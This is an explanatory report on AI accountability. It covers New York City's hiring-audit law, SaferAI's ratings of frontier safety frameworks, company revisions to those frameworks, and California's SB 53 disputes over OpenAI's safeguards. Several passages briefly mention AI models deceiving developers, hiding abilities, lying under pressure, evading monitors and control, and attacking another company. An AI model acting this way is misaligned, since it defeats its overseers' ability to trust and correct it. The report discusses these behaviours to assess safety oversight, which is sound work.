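Auditors can use "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and the city sets no requirements for how they produce it. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that used randomly generated scores, which can't show how a tool treats real people. An employer can also rely on data pooled from several companies if it contributes its own data or has never used the tool. The researchers found what appeared to be the same results in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. Pooling is legal, but readers often can't tell how much of the data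 came from a particular employer.

The employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor. The rule bars auditors who helped develop the tool or who have a financial interest in either company, but the city doesn't approve or license auditors. Two interviewees thought the fees could compromise an auditor's independence. Many interviewees had audited companies they already worked with, and some also sold those clients advice. Interviewees also reported that some employers had used another department of their own company as the auditor, which the rule appears to prohibit.

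These interviews cover a small group, and some of the auditors whose work was public declined to take part. But the auditors who did take part had a commercial interest in making the law look good, so their criticism of it is fairly persuasive.

### Two complaints in two years

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. In its guidance, the department asks people filing complaints to give the name and type of the tool and explain the suspected violation. But an applicant whose employer illegally sent no notice may not know that a tool was used.

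In June 2025 the department's commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the department had not received many complaints. She said in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and would continue its "education-first approach".

The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work that December, covering July 2023 to June 2025. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that the department received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time.

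Part of the reason was that complaints were misdirected. The state auditors made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, and 75 per cent of them never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of audits, the independence of auditors, the data and the way companies posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Nobody has proved the 17 violations, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases.

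The choice of companies may matter more than the missed violations. The department took the 32 names from lists of employers that had published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. It therefore checked employers that had at least tried to comply and did not scrutinize those that had published nothing.

Wright and colleagues thought that the department had no power to investigate without a complaint. The state auditors concluded that it could look for violations on its own initiative but rarely did, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post by Timko and Schmidt for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits.

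The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, track them, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why it got so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It also would not commit to fully investigating the 17 possible violations. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which was true, but it had hardly looked for any.

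The city has become more active since then. The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees. In May 2026 a council member proposed an AI oversight office within the department, which would take complaints and recommend enforcement but could not impose fines. The department also has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement, but that forecast is about the department as a whole, which enforces many other laws, so it is weak evidence that employers will face more checks on their hiring software.

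### What the law achieved

Defenders of the law say it created an audit practice and a common metric. One auditor saw it as a poor first attempt that would make later ones better.

Gerchick and colleagues found 11 auditors at work, and some auditors told Groves and colleagues that the audits had led clients to document their systems and think about bias for the first time. But the profession has no agreed standards, and the audits are not reliably annual. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023, but could find 2024 successors for only 13 of them.

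The common metric has been more successful. Because auditors report the same ratio for the same groups, researchers could combine 116 audits of different tools into one dataset. But auditors don't apply the formula consistently. The most-selected group's rate is the denominator, so no ratio should exceed 1, yet 54 per cent of the audits contained one that did because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

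There is no good evidence that the law has reduced discrimination, and a reduction would be hard to detect because so few employers publish audits. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York. That protects applicants from a biased algorithm, but recruiters may also be biased, and the employer does not have to publish recruiters' selection rates.

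## What the companies' frameworks commit them to

A New York employer can escape the hiring law through how it describes its own process. An AI company has even more freedom, because it writes the promises that outsiders will later hold it to. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) read twelve published frameworks to find out what each company had promised. The study, from SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, found that most of the commitments are too vague for an outsider to predict what a company will do, judge whether that would be enough, or tell whether the company kept its word.

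### How the scoring works

Stelling and colleagues marked each framework on 65 criteria, for a total of 780 marks. The criteria are adapted from practices in older industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. A criterion that a company never mentions gets 0%, one with sparse details gets 25%, and one with a structured approach but important gaps gets 50%. Commitments worded as "we will" score higher than those worded as "we may". The researchers explain each mark and quote any relevant passage.

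The marks are then combined by weight. Anthropic, for example, got these marks for how it tests models for dangerous abilities:

| Criterion | Weight | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Testers try as hard as a real attacker would | 30% | 75% |
| The company says how often it tests | 25% | 100% |
| Tests allow for later improvements to the model | 15% | 50% |
| Outsiders vet the test plans | 15% | 10% |
| Outsiders repeat the tests | 15% | 50% |

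score = 0.30 × 75 + 0.25 × 100 + 0.15 × 50 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.15 × 50 = 64%

That was the best result on testing. Over the whole framework, nobody did nearly as well:

| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
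| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
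| Best mark on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

The last row describes a hypothetical company that matches the best of the twelve companies on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median, so immature science can't fully explain the low scores.

Governance has the most room for improvement. Seven of the twelve frameworks score zero on internal audit, and eight score zero on having an executive in charge of risk. Banks have long had both, and an AI company could copy them without waiting for any research. Risk analysis is harder, and even the best answers combined score only 39%. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but neither it nor any other company states what probability of such harm it would accept.

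### Three clauses and their marks

Anthropic earned its 100% for promising, in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025), to fully reassess a model after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated improvements. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms, so doubling both computing power and efficiency makes a fourfold increase. Outsiders can track the six months but can't measure effective compute.

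In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its online change log (Anthropic, 2026) that it had finished its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the deadline to six months, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse. Naver, a South Korean company, promises tests every three months and scored 90% on this criterion. The criterion rewards a company for stating a schedule clearly, whether or not the schedule is demanding.

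The other two clauses cover what a company will do if its safeguards are inadequate. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if running it would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the chance of a catastrophe. This clause binds xAI to very little, yet xAI scored 50%, the same as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, because it got credit for setting numerical conditions on release. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on a test that pressures it to lie. Anyone with the results could check those conditions, but a model that lied 49% of the time on that test would meet the honesty condition. xAI also says that the benefits of a release may outweigh the risks a test has found.

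Google DeepMind scored only 10% for its version, which says it will release a model "only after the appropriate governance function" finds the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. The clause contains no promise to stop development and doesn't name who decides. But "only after" is firmer than "may", and another marker could easily have given the two companies closer scores.

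The overall scores also hide how much these clauses matter. The promise to stop carries 20 per cent of a section that makes up 65 per cent of one of the four groups:

share of total score = 0.25 × 0.65 × 0.20 = 3.25%

A company that dropped a promise worth 50% would lose about 1.6 points overall. For readers who care most about whether a company would stop, the mark for that promise is more useful than the total.

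### What a score leaves out

The study scores what companies write in their frameworks rather than what they do, so it underrates careful companies with thin frameworks and overrates companies that promise a lot and do little. For example, Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI promised in its framework to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which companies usually report them. The scores also reflect whether a company describes a process, not how good the process is, so a threshold set too high to catch anything dangerous can still score well.

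The benchmark is SaferAI's own. Three of the researchers, Campos, Murray and Papadatos, also helped write the model framework it is based on, and the team describes the benchmark as an aspiration. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that ranked third. The researchers disclose this, but it is a reason to treat G42's rank with some caution.

Companies outside the study's five leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) received 16 of the 65 best marks. Smaller developers may have good ideas that the leaders should copy. They may also find ambitious promises easier to make, because their models are less likely to reach the point where the promises apply.

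### Wording that defeats checking

Most of the twelve frameworks use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" in their most important promises, including those about whether to pause. Suppose Tern, the invented company, wrote, "If our filter fails its test, we may consider delaying release, as appropriate." Tern could release the model the next morning or hold it back for a year without contradicting that sentence.

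Many frameworks also leave the final decision to executives' judgement. Ten of the twelve set out a reasonably clear procedure for decisions on release, but OpenAI's ends with its leadership, which is responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided, so outsiders at least knew whom to question. Outsiders can't identify such a person at Google DeepMind, where an unnamed "governance function" decides.

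A subtler problem arises when companies measure risk against their rivals. Meta's most serious threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also allow themselves to consider what competitors have released. Tern's threshold of 1.5 compares people who use its model with people who use a search engine. Suppose it counted only the help its model gives beyond the best rival model:

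| Release | Help compared with a search engine | Extra help beyond the last release |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's first model | 1.4 times | – |
| Tern's model | 1.6 times | 0.2 |
| Rival's second model | 1.8 times | 0.2 |
| Tern's next model | 2.0 times | 0.2 |

Each release looks like a small step, so neither company has to act, even though the last model is well past Tern's original limit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, replies that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards. That may be true, but it supports rules that bind every company. A company that adopts a relative threshold on its own makes its safety standard depend on its least careful competitor.

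Some companies promise to develop safeguards later. Google DeepMind expects that future models may be able to reason about undermining human control in ways that monitors can't detect, and writes that it is "actively researching approaches" to this problem. The promise is honest, since nobody has a proven method, but it gives outsiders nothing to assess. The median score for safeguards against loss of control is only 6%.

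### The case for leaving room

The usual defence of loose wording is that fixed rules age badly when the science is young. Anthropic's own experience is some of the best evidence for it. In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the first version of its policy:

- It finished a round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy with better ones, though the policy arguably required an amendment first.
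- It left some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some tests.
- It did not design one set of tests to show the safety margin that the policy demanded, a sixfold increase in scale, because its methods could not give confident predictions of that kind.

The second and fourth cases support the case for flexibility, because the rule required an outdated test or a measurement that nobody knew how to make. The other two don't, because Anthropic knew how to run the tests on time and with the standard techniques but didn't do so. Anthropic judged that all four cases posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of its compliance.

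Anthropic could admit its lapse only because its policy was specific. If it had promised to test "regularly, using appropriate methods", it would have had nothing to report. Stelling and colleagues accept that loose wording may suit a framework meant to help a company learn, and they think current frameworks serve learning better than accountability. But a company can have much of both if it keeps its rules specific and changes them openly, though whether this works depends on how it makes the changes.

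### Revisions at Google DeepMind, xAI and OpenAI

Google DeepMind announced version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025, under the title "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework". The new version covers more of the main kinds of risk than any of its competitors' frameworks, including harmful manipulation. But SaferAI compared it with version 2.0 and found that several promises had become weaker or less precise:

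| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of AI research that counts as dangerous | Substantial, for example twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial compared with "historical rates" |
| Cyberattack thresholds | Two, with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Updates to the safety case | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Who reviews decisions | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |
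| Rivals' models | No provision | Can help to justify a release |

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, so a reader can't tell which ones Google DeepMind made for good reasons. Some may have been reasonable, for example if the company learned that a benchmark measured the wrong thing or if it reorganised a council.

xAI's changes look worse. Its February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds and a commitment to have outsiders attack its safeguards. The final version, published in August, had neither, and "would" had become "may" in many places. In July, between the two, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The draft was not a final policy, so xAI broke no promise. Even so, readers who had relied on it would have expected the thresholds to trigger safeguards, not to disappear.

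OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version dropped the safety drills promised in the first version, a draft from 2023. It also dropped a programme to look for new kinds of catastrophic risk, although the draft had warned that its own list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It added a clause that lets OpenAI take account of the safeguards its competitors use. OpenAI said it ended the drills to concentrate on "continuously red-teaming" its safeguards, which means having people attack them to find weaknesses. Outsiders therefore know what OpenAI gave up and what it intended to do instead, even if they disagree with the choice. OpenAI now has a second safety document, the Frontier Governance Framework.

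### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic explains its revisions more fully than the other companies do, and it has also made the largest revision. It keeps the old versions of its policy on its website, with the edits marked in most of the newer ones.

The edits before 2026 tightened some commitments and loosened others. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help a state's weapons programme, and split its threshold for automated AI research in two. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard that protects its more dangerous models. The threats covered by the standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the revision also excluded all other sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus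 4. The revision was public, but loosening a rule just before it takes effect gives readers good reason to doubt the company's next rule.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with two lists. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and the second covers what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep the risk low, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

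Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, gives a collective action problem as its reason. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. The policy says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

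Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework already let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. To do so, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and invest heavily in persuading the American government to regulate. Under the rewritten framework, Anthropic no longer needs this exception, because it can fall short of its own recommendations without declaring exceptional circumstances.

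The timing also invites suspicion. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic therefore dropped its main commitment when that commitment was close to constraining it. This does not prove that the threshold prompted the rewrite, which must have taken much longer than two weeks to prepare.

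Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, is also cautiously sympathetic. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't follow, but that the net effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react.

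The honesty argument is partly persuasive, because the new policy shows a gap that the old one hid. For models that could help a well-funded team create a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers secure the weights to roughly the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Its own plan is to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on early detection. Anyone can now see that Anthropic promises less than it thinks safety requires. But under the old policy, if Anthropic had released a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, it would have had to break its commitment, invoke the exit or amend the policy, and outsiders could have noticed any of the three.

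Some parts of the policy have become more definite. When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted more transparency and accountability. It added regular risk reports, some of them reviewed by outsiders, and a public roadmap of safety goals. One goal is for its staff to become better at finding ways past its safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to do so through its bug bounty programme. But the goals are "not hard commitments", and Anthropic will grade its own progress. By April it had declared two of them achieved.

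The thresholds are also clearer than before. One applies when AI doubles the pace of AI progress, and a footnote in Anthropic's current version shows what that means. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times

doubled pace: 9 × 9 = 81 times, or two years' growth in one

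Anthropic clarified this in April 2026, after readers noticed that version 3.0 could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. The correction shows that people outside the company read the text closely and that Anthropic listens to them. The meaning it chose also probably suits Anthropic better. Doubling researchers' productivity won't necessarily double progress, so a model will reach this threshold later than it would under the other reading.

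Later updates gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside Anthropic's board that helps oversee the company. The trust can now ask for an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. This improves oversight, but reviewers can only judge Anthropic's conduct against the company's promises, which have become less demanding, or against their own view of what is safe.

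### A template anyone can copy

A company that has to write a framework can now start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), an editable template that METR has placed in the public domain. The August 2025 version follows the EU code of practice. The November version adds California's SB 53 and a key that shows which clauses come from which source. It also adds a change log section, which would help with the problem of unexplained revisions if companies filled it in.

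The template could make frameworks much easier to compare. At the moment, each company sets its own threshold in its own words. One of the template's risk tiers for cyberattacks begins when a model succeeds half the time on problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. If five companies adopted that tier, a journalist could ask all five whether their latest model had reached it, and would know what the answers meant. The template also suggests a common timetable, with quick tests each time effective compute doubles and, for the most capable models on the market, a full assessment at least every six months.

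Companies can copy the easy parts of the template and skip the hard ones. The template gives the developer finished sentences about reviewing risks to public health and promoting a healthy risk culture. It has placeholders where the developer must supply its own reasoning, such as "[Add justification for chosen trigger points.]" A company could delete the placeholders, keep the finished sentences and quickly have a framework that looks respectable. Accounting firms' databases of risk factors have helped to spread standard wording through annual reports in much the same way, and the software that measures boilerplate in those reports would also work on frameworks. A copied framework might even do well in a study like SaferAI's, which gives marks for describing a process.

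METR warns in the November version of the template, "We do not believe it is state-of-the-art", and it doesn't think the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. The EU code requires a state-of-the-art framework, so by METR's own account, a company that only fills in the blanks would fall short of the code. The template is most useful for definitions and units, which ought to be the same everywhere. Safeguards and the reasons for them should differ between companies because their models and customers differ.

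### Whether ratings change what companies disclose

SaferAI is one of several groups that publicly grade AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses 33 indicators in six areas, and the website AI Lab Watch also scores the main developers. Both cover more than frameworks, which is partly why the raters disagree. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the AI Safety Index also ranks Google DeepMind higher. These differences are legitimate, but they let a company quote only its most favorable rating.

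Stelling and colleagues hope that ratings will push companies to improve, and they cite four works as evidence that companies respond to public evaluation. Three are about corporate reputation in general rather than AI companies. The fourth is a study of contraceptive use among Nigerian schoolchildren, which must have been cited by mistake.

The record since SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024 is not encouraging. Over the next year, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all revised their frameworks in ways that lowered some of their marks. The companies may have improved in other respects, and nobody knows what they would have done without the ratings. The two rounds of ratings also aren't directly comparable, because the first covered everything the companies had published and the second covered only their frameworks. But one company replaced three named councils with an "appropriate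 governance function", which it probably would not have done if it had feared a bad mark.

The restaurant grades in Los Angeles affected sales because diners saw them at the door. Someone choosing an AI model has little reason to look up a developer's mark for risk governance, and a low mark doesn't stop the developer from selling its products. Ratings may still matter indirectly, by showing regulators and investors which promises are missing and which ones another company has already made.

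Legal duties seem to have a more visible effect. In December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. The company uses separate documents like this one to meet legal requirements and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. SaferAI scored the voluntary policy because it was the more comprehensive of the two.

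## California's SB 53 and OpenAI's two safety documents

Under SB 53, a large AI company that fails to follow its own safety framework breaks California law. But the company still decides what goes into the framework, so this duty is only as demanding as the text it writes. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, has made two separate public accusations that OpenAI broke the law, and both depend largely on how OpenAI worded its own documents.

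### What the law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. In his signing statement, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The online archive AGORA has the full text of the statute in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, counting affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Ten thousand chips that each perform a quadrillion operations a second would need about 116 days to do this. Outsiders can't measure the computing directly, but few companies work on this scale, so guessing whom the law covers is much easier than it was with New York City's hiring law. A smaller company that trains such a model has lighter duties,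 such as publishing the model's release date and intended uses.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting thresholds for dangerous abilities and testing models against them
3. applying safeguards based on the results
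4. reviewing tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights
8. responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure through internal governance that staff follow these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models

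A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control.

SB 53 makes companies describe their approach to each subject but sets no minimum standard for that approach. A company that wrote "we use outside experts when we consider it helpful" would have described its approach to the fifth subject.

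When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report, which can be part of the system card. The report must summarise the risk assessments made under the framework, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and any other steps the company took to follow the framework. The company can remove trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must explain what kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years.

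A company can change its framework at any time, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Suppose Tern, the invented company, is large enough for the law to apply. On 1 March it drops a rule, and on 2 March it releases a model that would have broken that rule. Tern has until 31 March to publish the change, so outsiders could spend most of the month checking the model against a rule Tern had already dropped.

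The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, or whether the company follows its framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, but this exception does not excuse a failure to follow the framework. Suppose Tern's framework promises a test on sixty people. A contractor recruits only forty but tells Tern that it recruited sixty, and Tern repeats the figure in its system card. The exception would probably protect Tern's statement, but Tern would still have failed to run the test it promised.

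Penalties under SB 53 depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. Only California's Attorney General can sue to collect them. Shareholders could sue Alphabet and Facebook over their risk factors, but a watchdog that finds a breach of SB 53 can only complain to the Attorney General or the press.

### What legislators took out

Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, after the 2024 session and convened a group of experts to advise on a replacement. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, calls the new bill "very light-touch" and lists how legislators had narrowed it further to meet opponents' objections:

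| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | Version that became law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | $100 million | $500 million |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Leaves out contractors |
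| False or misleading statements | No good-faith exception | Good-faith exception |

Legislators also narrowed the definition of the incidents that companies must report.

The audits would have started too late to settle any dispute in 2026. But without them, the law never requires an outsider to compare what a company did with what it promised. The change to internal-use assessments matters sooner, because it hides the risks of models that the public can't try.

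Ziosi (2026) defends the law's general approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting it into practice. AI companies have most of the relevant expertise, and a detailed rule could soon be obsolete, so California lets companies design their own practices and collects evidence for later laws. This is a reasonable way to avoid outdated rules, but it depends on the state being able to check what companies tell it, and SB 53 gives it few ways to do that. The state receives confidential summaries and incident reports, and employees who work on these risks can report a violation to the Attorney General without retaliation. Ziosi also concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

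New York and Illinois have followed California's model. New York's RAISE Act also requires companies to publish a framework and follow it. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's survey of broken promises, criticizes both the California and New York laws for leaving companies to check themselves. New York's law therefore doesn't fill the gap California left when it dropped audits.

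### The missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

The first dispute began about a month after SB 53 took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promises in that framework not to release a model rated high until it has put safeguards in place.

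The disputed clause concerns safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses a model at large scale internally. These safeguards are supposed to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or otherwise works against their intentions. The Midas Project said that the high rating triggered this clause and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release.

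Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports OpenAI's answer. The company said it was confident that it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. According to that report, OpenAI needs the extra safeguards only if high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for a long time. The two readings are:

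Midas Project: high cyber rating → misalignment safeguards

OpenAI: high cyber rating + long-range autonomy → misalignment safeguards

OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, so on its reading the safeguards did not apply. It based its assessment of the model's autonomy on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, and has acknowledged that it has no definitive test for this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already had the highest scores on benchmarks of autonomous work. It also argued that if the clause was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

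Other readers sided with the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, which sponsored SB 53, wrote that the clause "doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher, the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. Calvin and the Midas Project were not neutral, but OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the opposite reading.

OpenAI's reading makes some technical sense. A model that can find software flaws but loses track of its task after an hour is less likely to escape control than one that can stay on task for days. But in defending itself, OpenAI also concedes that its framework was unclear about when an important safeguard applied. Even if OpenAI followed the clause as it understood it, outsiders could not have used the clause to predict what the company would do.

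Near the start of its safety report, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards". Much later, Gallagher notes, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. This acknowledgment suggests that OpenAI knew about the problem before anyone complained. It also makes it harder to argue that OpenAI misled the public, because the company disclosed its interpretation of the framework. But if a court found that the clause applied, good faith would not excuse OpenAI's failure to follow it.

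A company that decides whether its own model has reached a trigger is tempted to decide that it hasn't, just as a restaurant inspector is tempted to give the better grade when a score is near the cut-off. Gallagher quotes Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky as saying that the company's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though Karnofsky doesn't think it made unreasonable decisions as a result. OpenAI had a similar reason to conclude that its model lacked autonomy, and it didn't need an outsider to agree.

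In July, after OpenAI's models attacked another company, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly put the misalignment safeguards in place.

### The document OpenAI wrote for the law

By then OpenAI had a separate legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published on 28 May 2026 to meet SB 53 and the EU code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The new document applies the relevant parts of that approach to specific legal duties.

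OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" under California law. The safeguard clause from the February dispute is in the older Preparedness Framework, not the new document. A lawyer could argue that the clause still binds OpenAI, because the new document refers readers to the older one for more detail and describes the two together as OpenAI's practices. But that would be harder to prove than a breach of the new document itself.

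The twenty-page document covers most of the subjects on SB 53's list, some of them much more precisely than others:

| Subject in SB 53 | What OpenAI writes | Could an outsider see a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and for loss of control | Only if OpenAI publishes the tiers |
| Safeguards | "appropriate safety mitigations" | No |
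| Outside assessment | "may solicit and obtain input" from experts | No, because "may" allows it to ask nobody |
| Changes to the framework | Will publish material changes and reasons within 30 days | Yes, if the outsider knows that a change has taken effect |
| Security of model weights | Lists encryption, access controls and outside certification | Partly, by asking for the certificates |
| Internal use | Covers it "in some cases" | Rarely |

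The tiers are more concrete than many of the thresholds in other companies' frameworks. For example, a model reaches the second CBRN tier if it gives a novice "meaningful" help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. "Meaningful" is vague, but the fixed date means OpenAI can't excuse each new model by comparing it with a competitor's recent release.

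However, the document doesn't say what happens when a model reaches a tier. OpenAI promises only to tailor its safeguards to a model's abilities and not to release a model whose remaining risk is above an "acceptable" level. It doesn't say which tiers are acceptable or with what safeguards. A reader who learned that a model was in tier 3 for loss of control would know that it was dangerous, but couldn't predict whether OpenAI would release it. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), a report on the second dispute, says that OpenAI committed itself to different safeguards for each tier, but the document doesn't list safeguards by tier.

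OpenAI also writes in the document that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, though it does not quite promise to keep doing so. In February it had done nearly the opposite with long-range autonomy, treating the capability as absent because the model had not demonstrated it in indirect tests.

### Three releases without risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. After publishing the new framework, OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini found no mention of the new risk tiers in their system cards.

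OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It pointed to the tests in its system cards and repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach, while the newer Frontier Governance Framework "explains how those safety and security practices align with specific regulatory ...". OpenAI was thus describing the newer document as an explanation of what it does elsewhere, but under SB 53 a company has to keep the promises in its framework.

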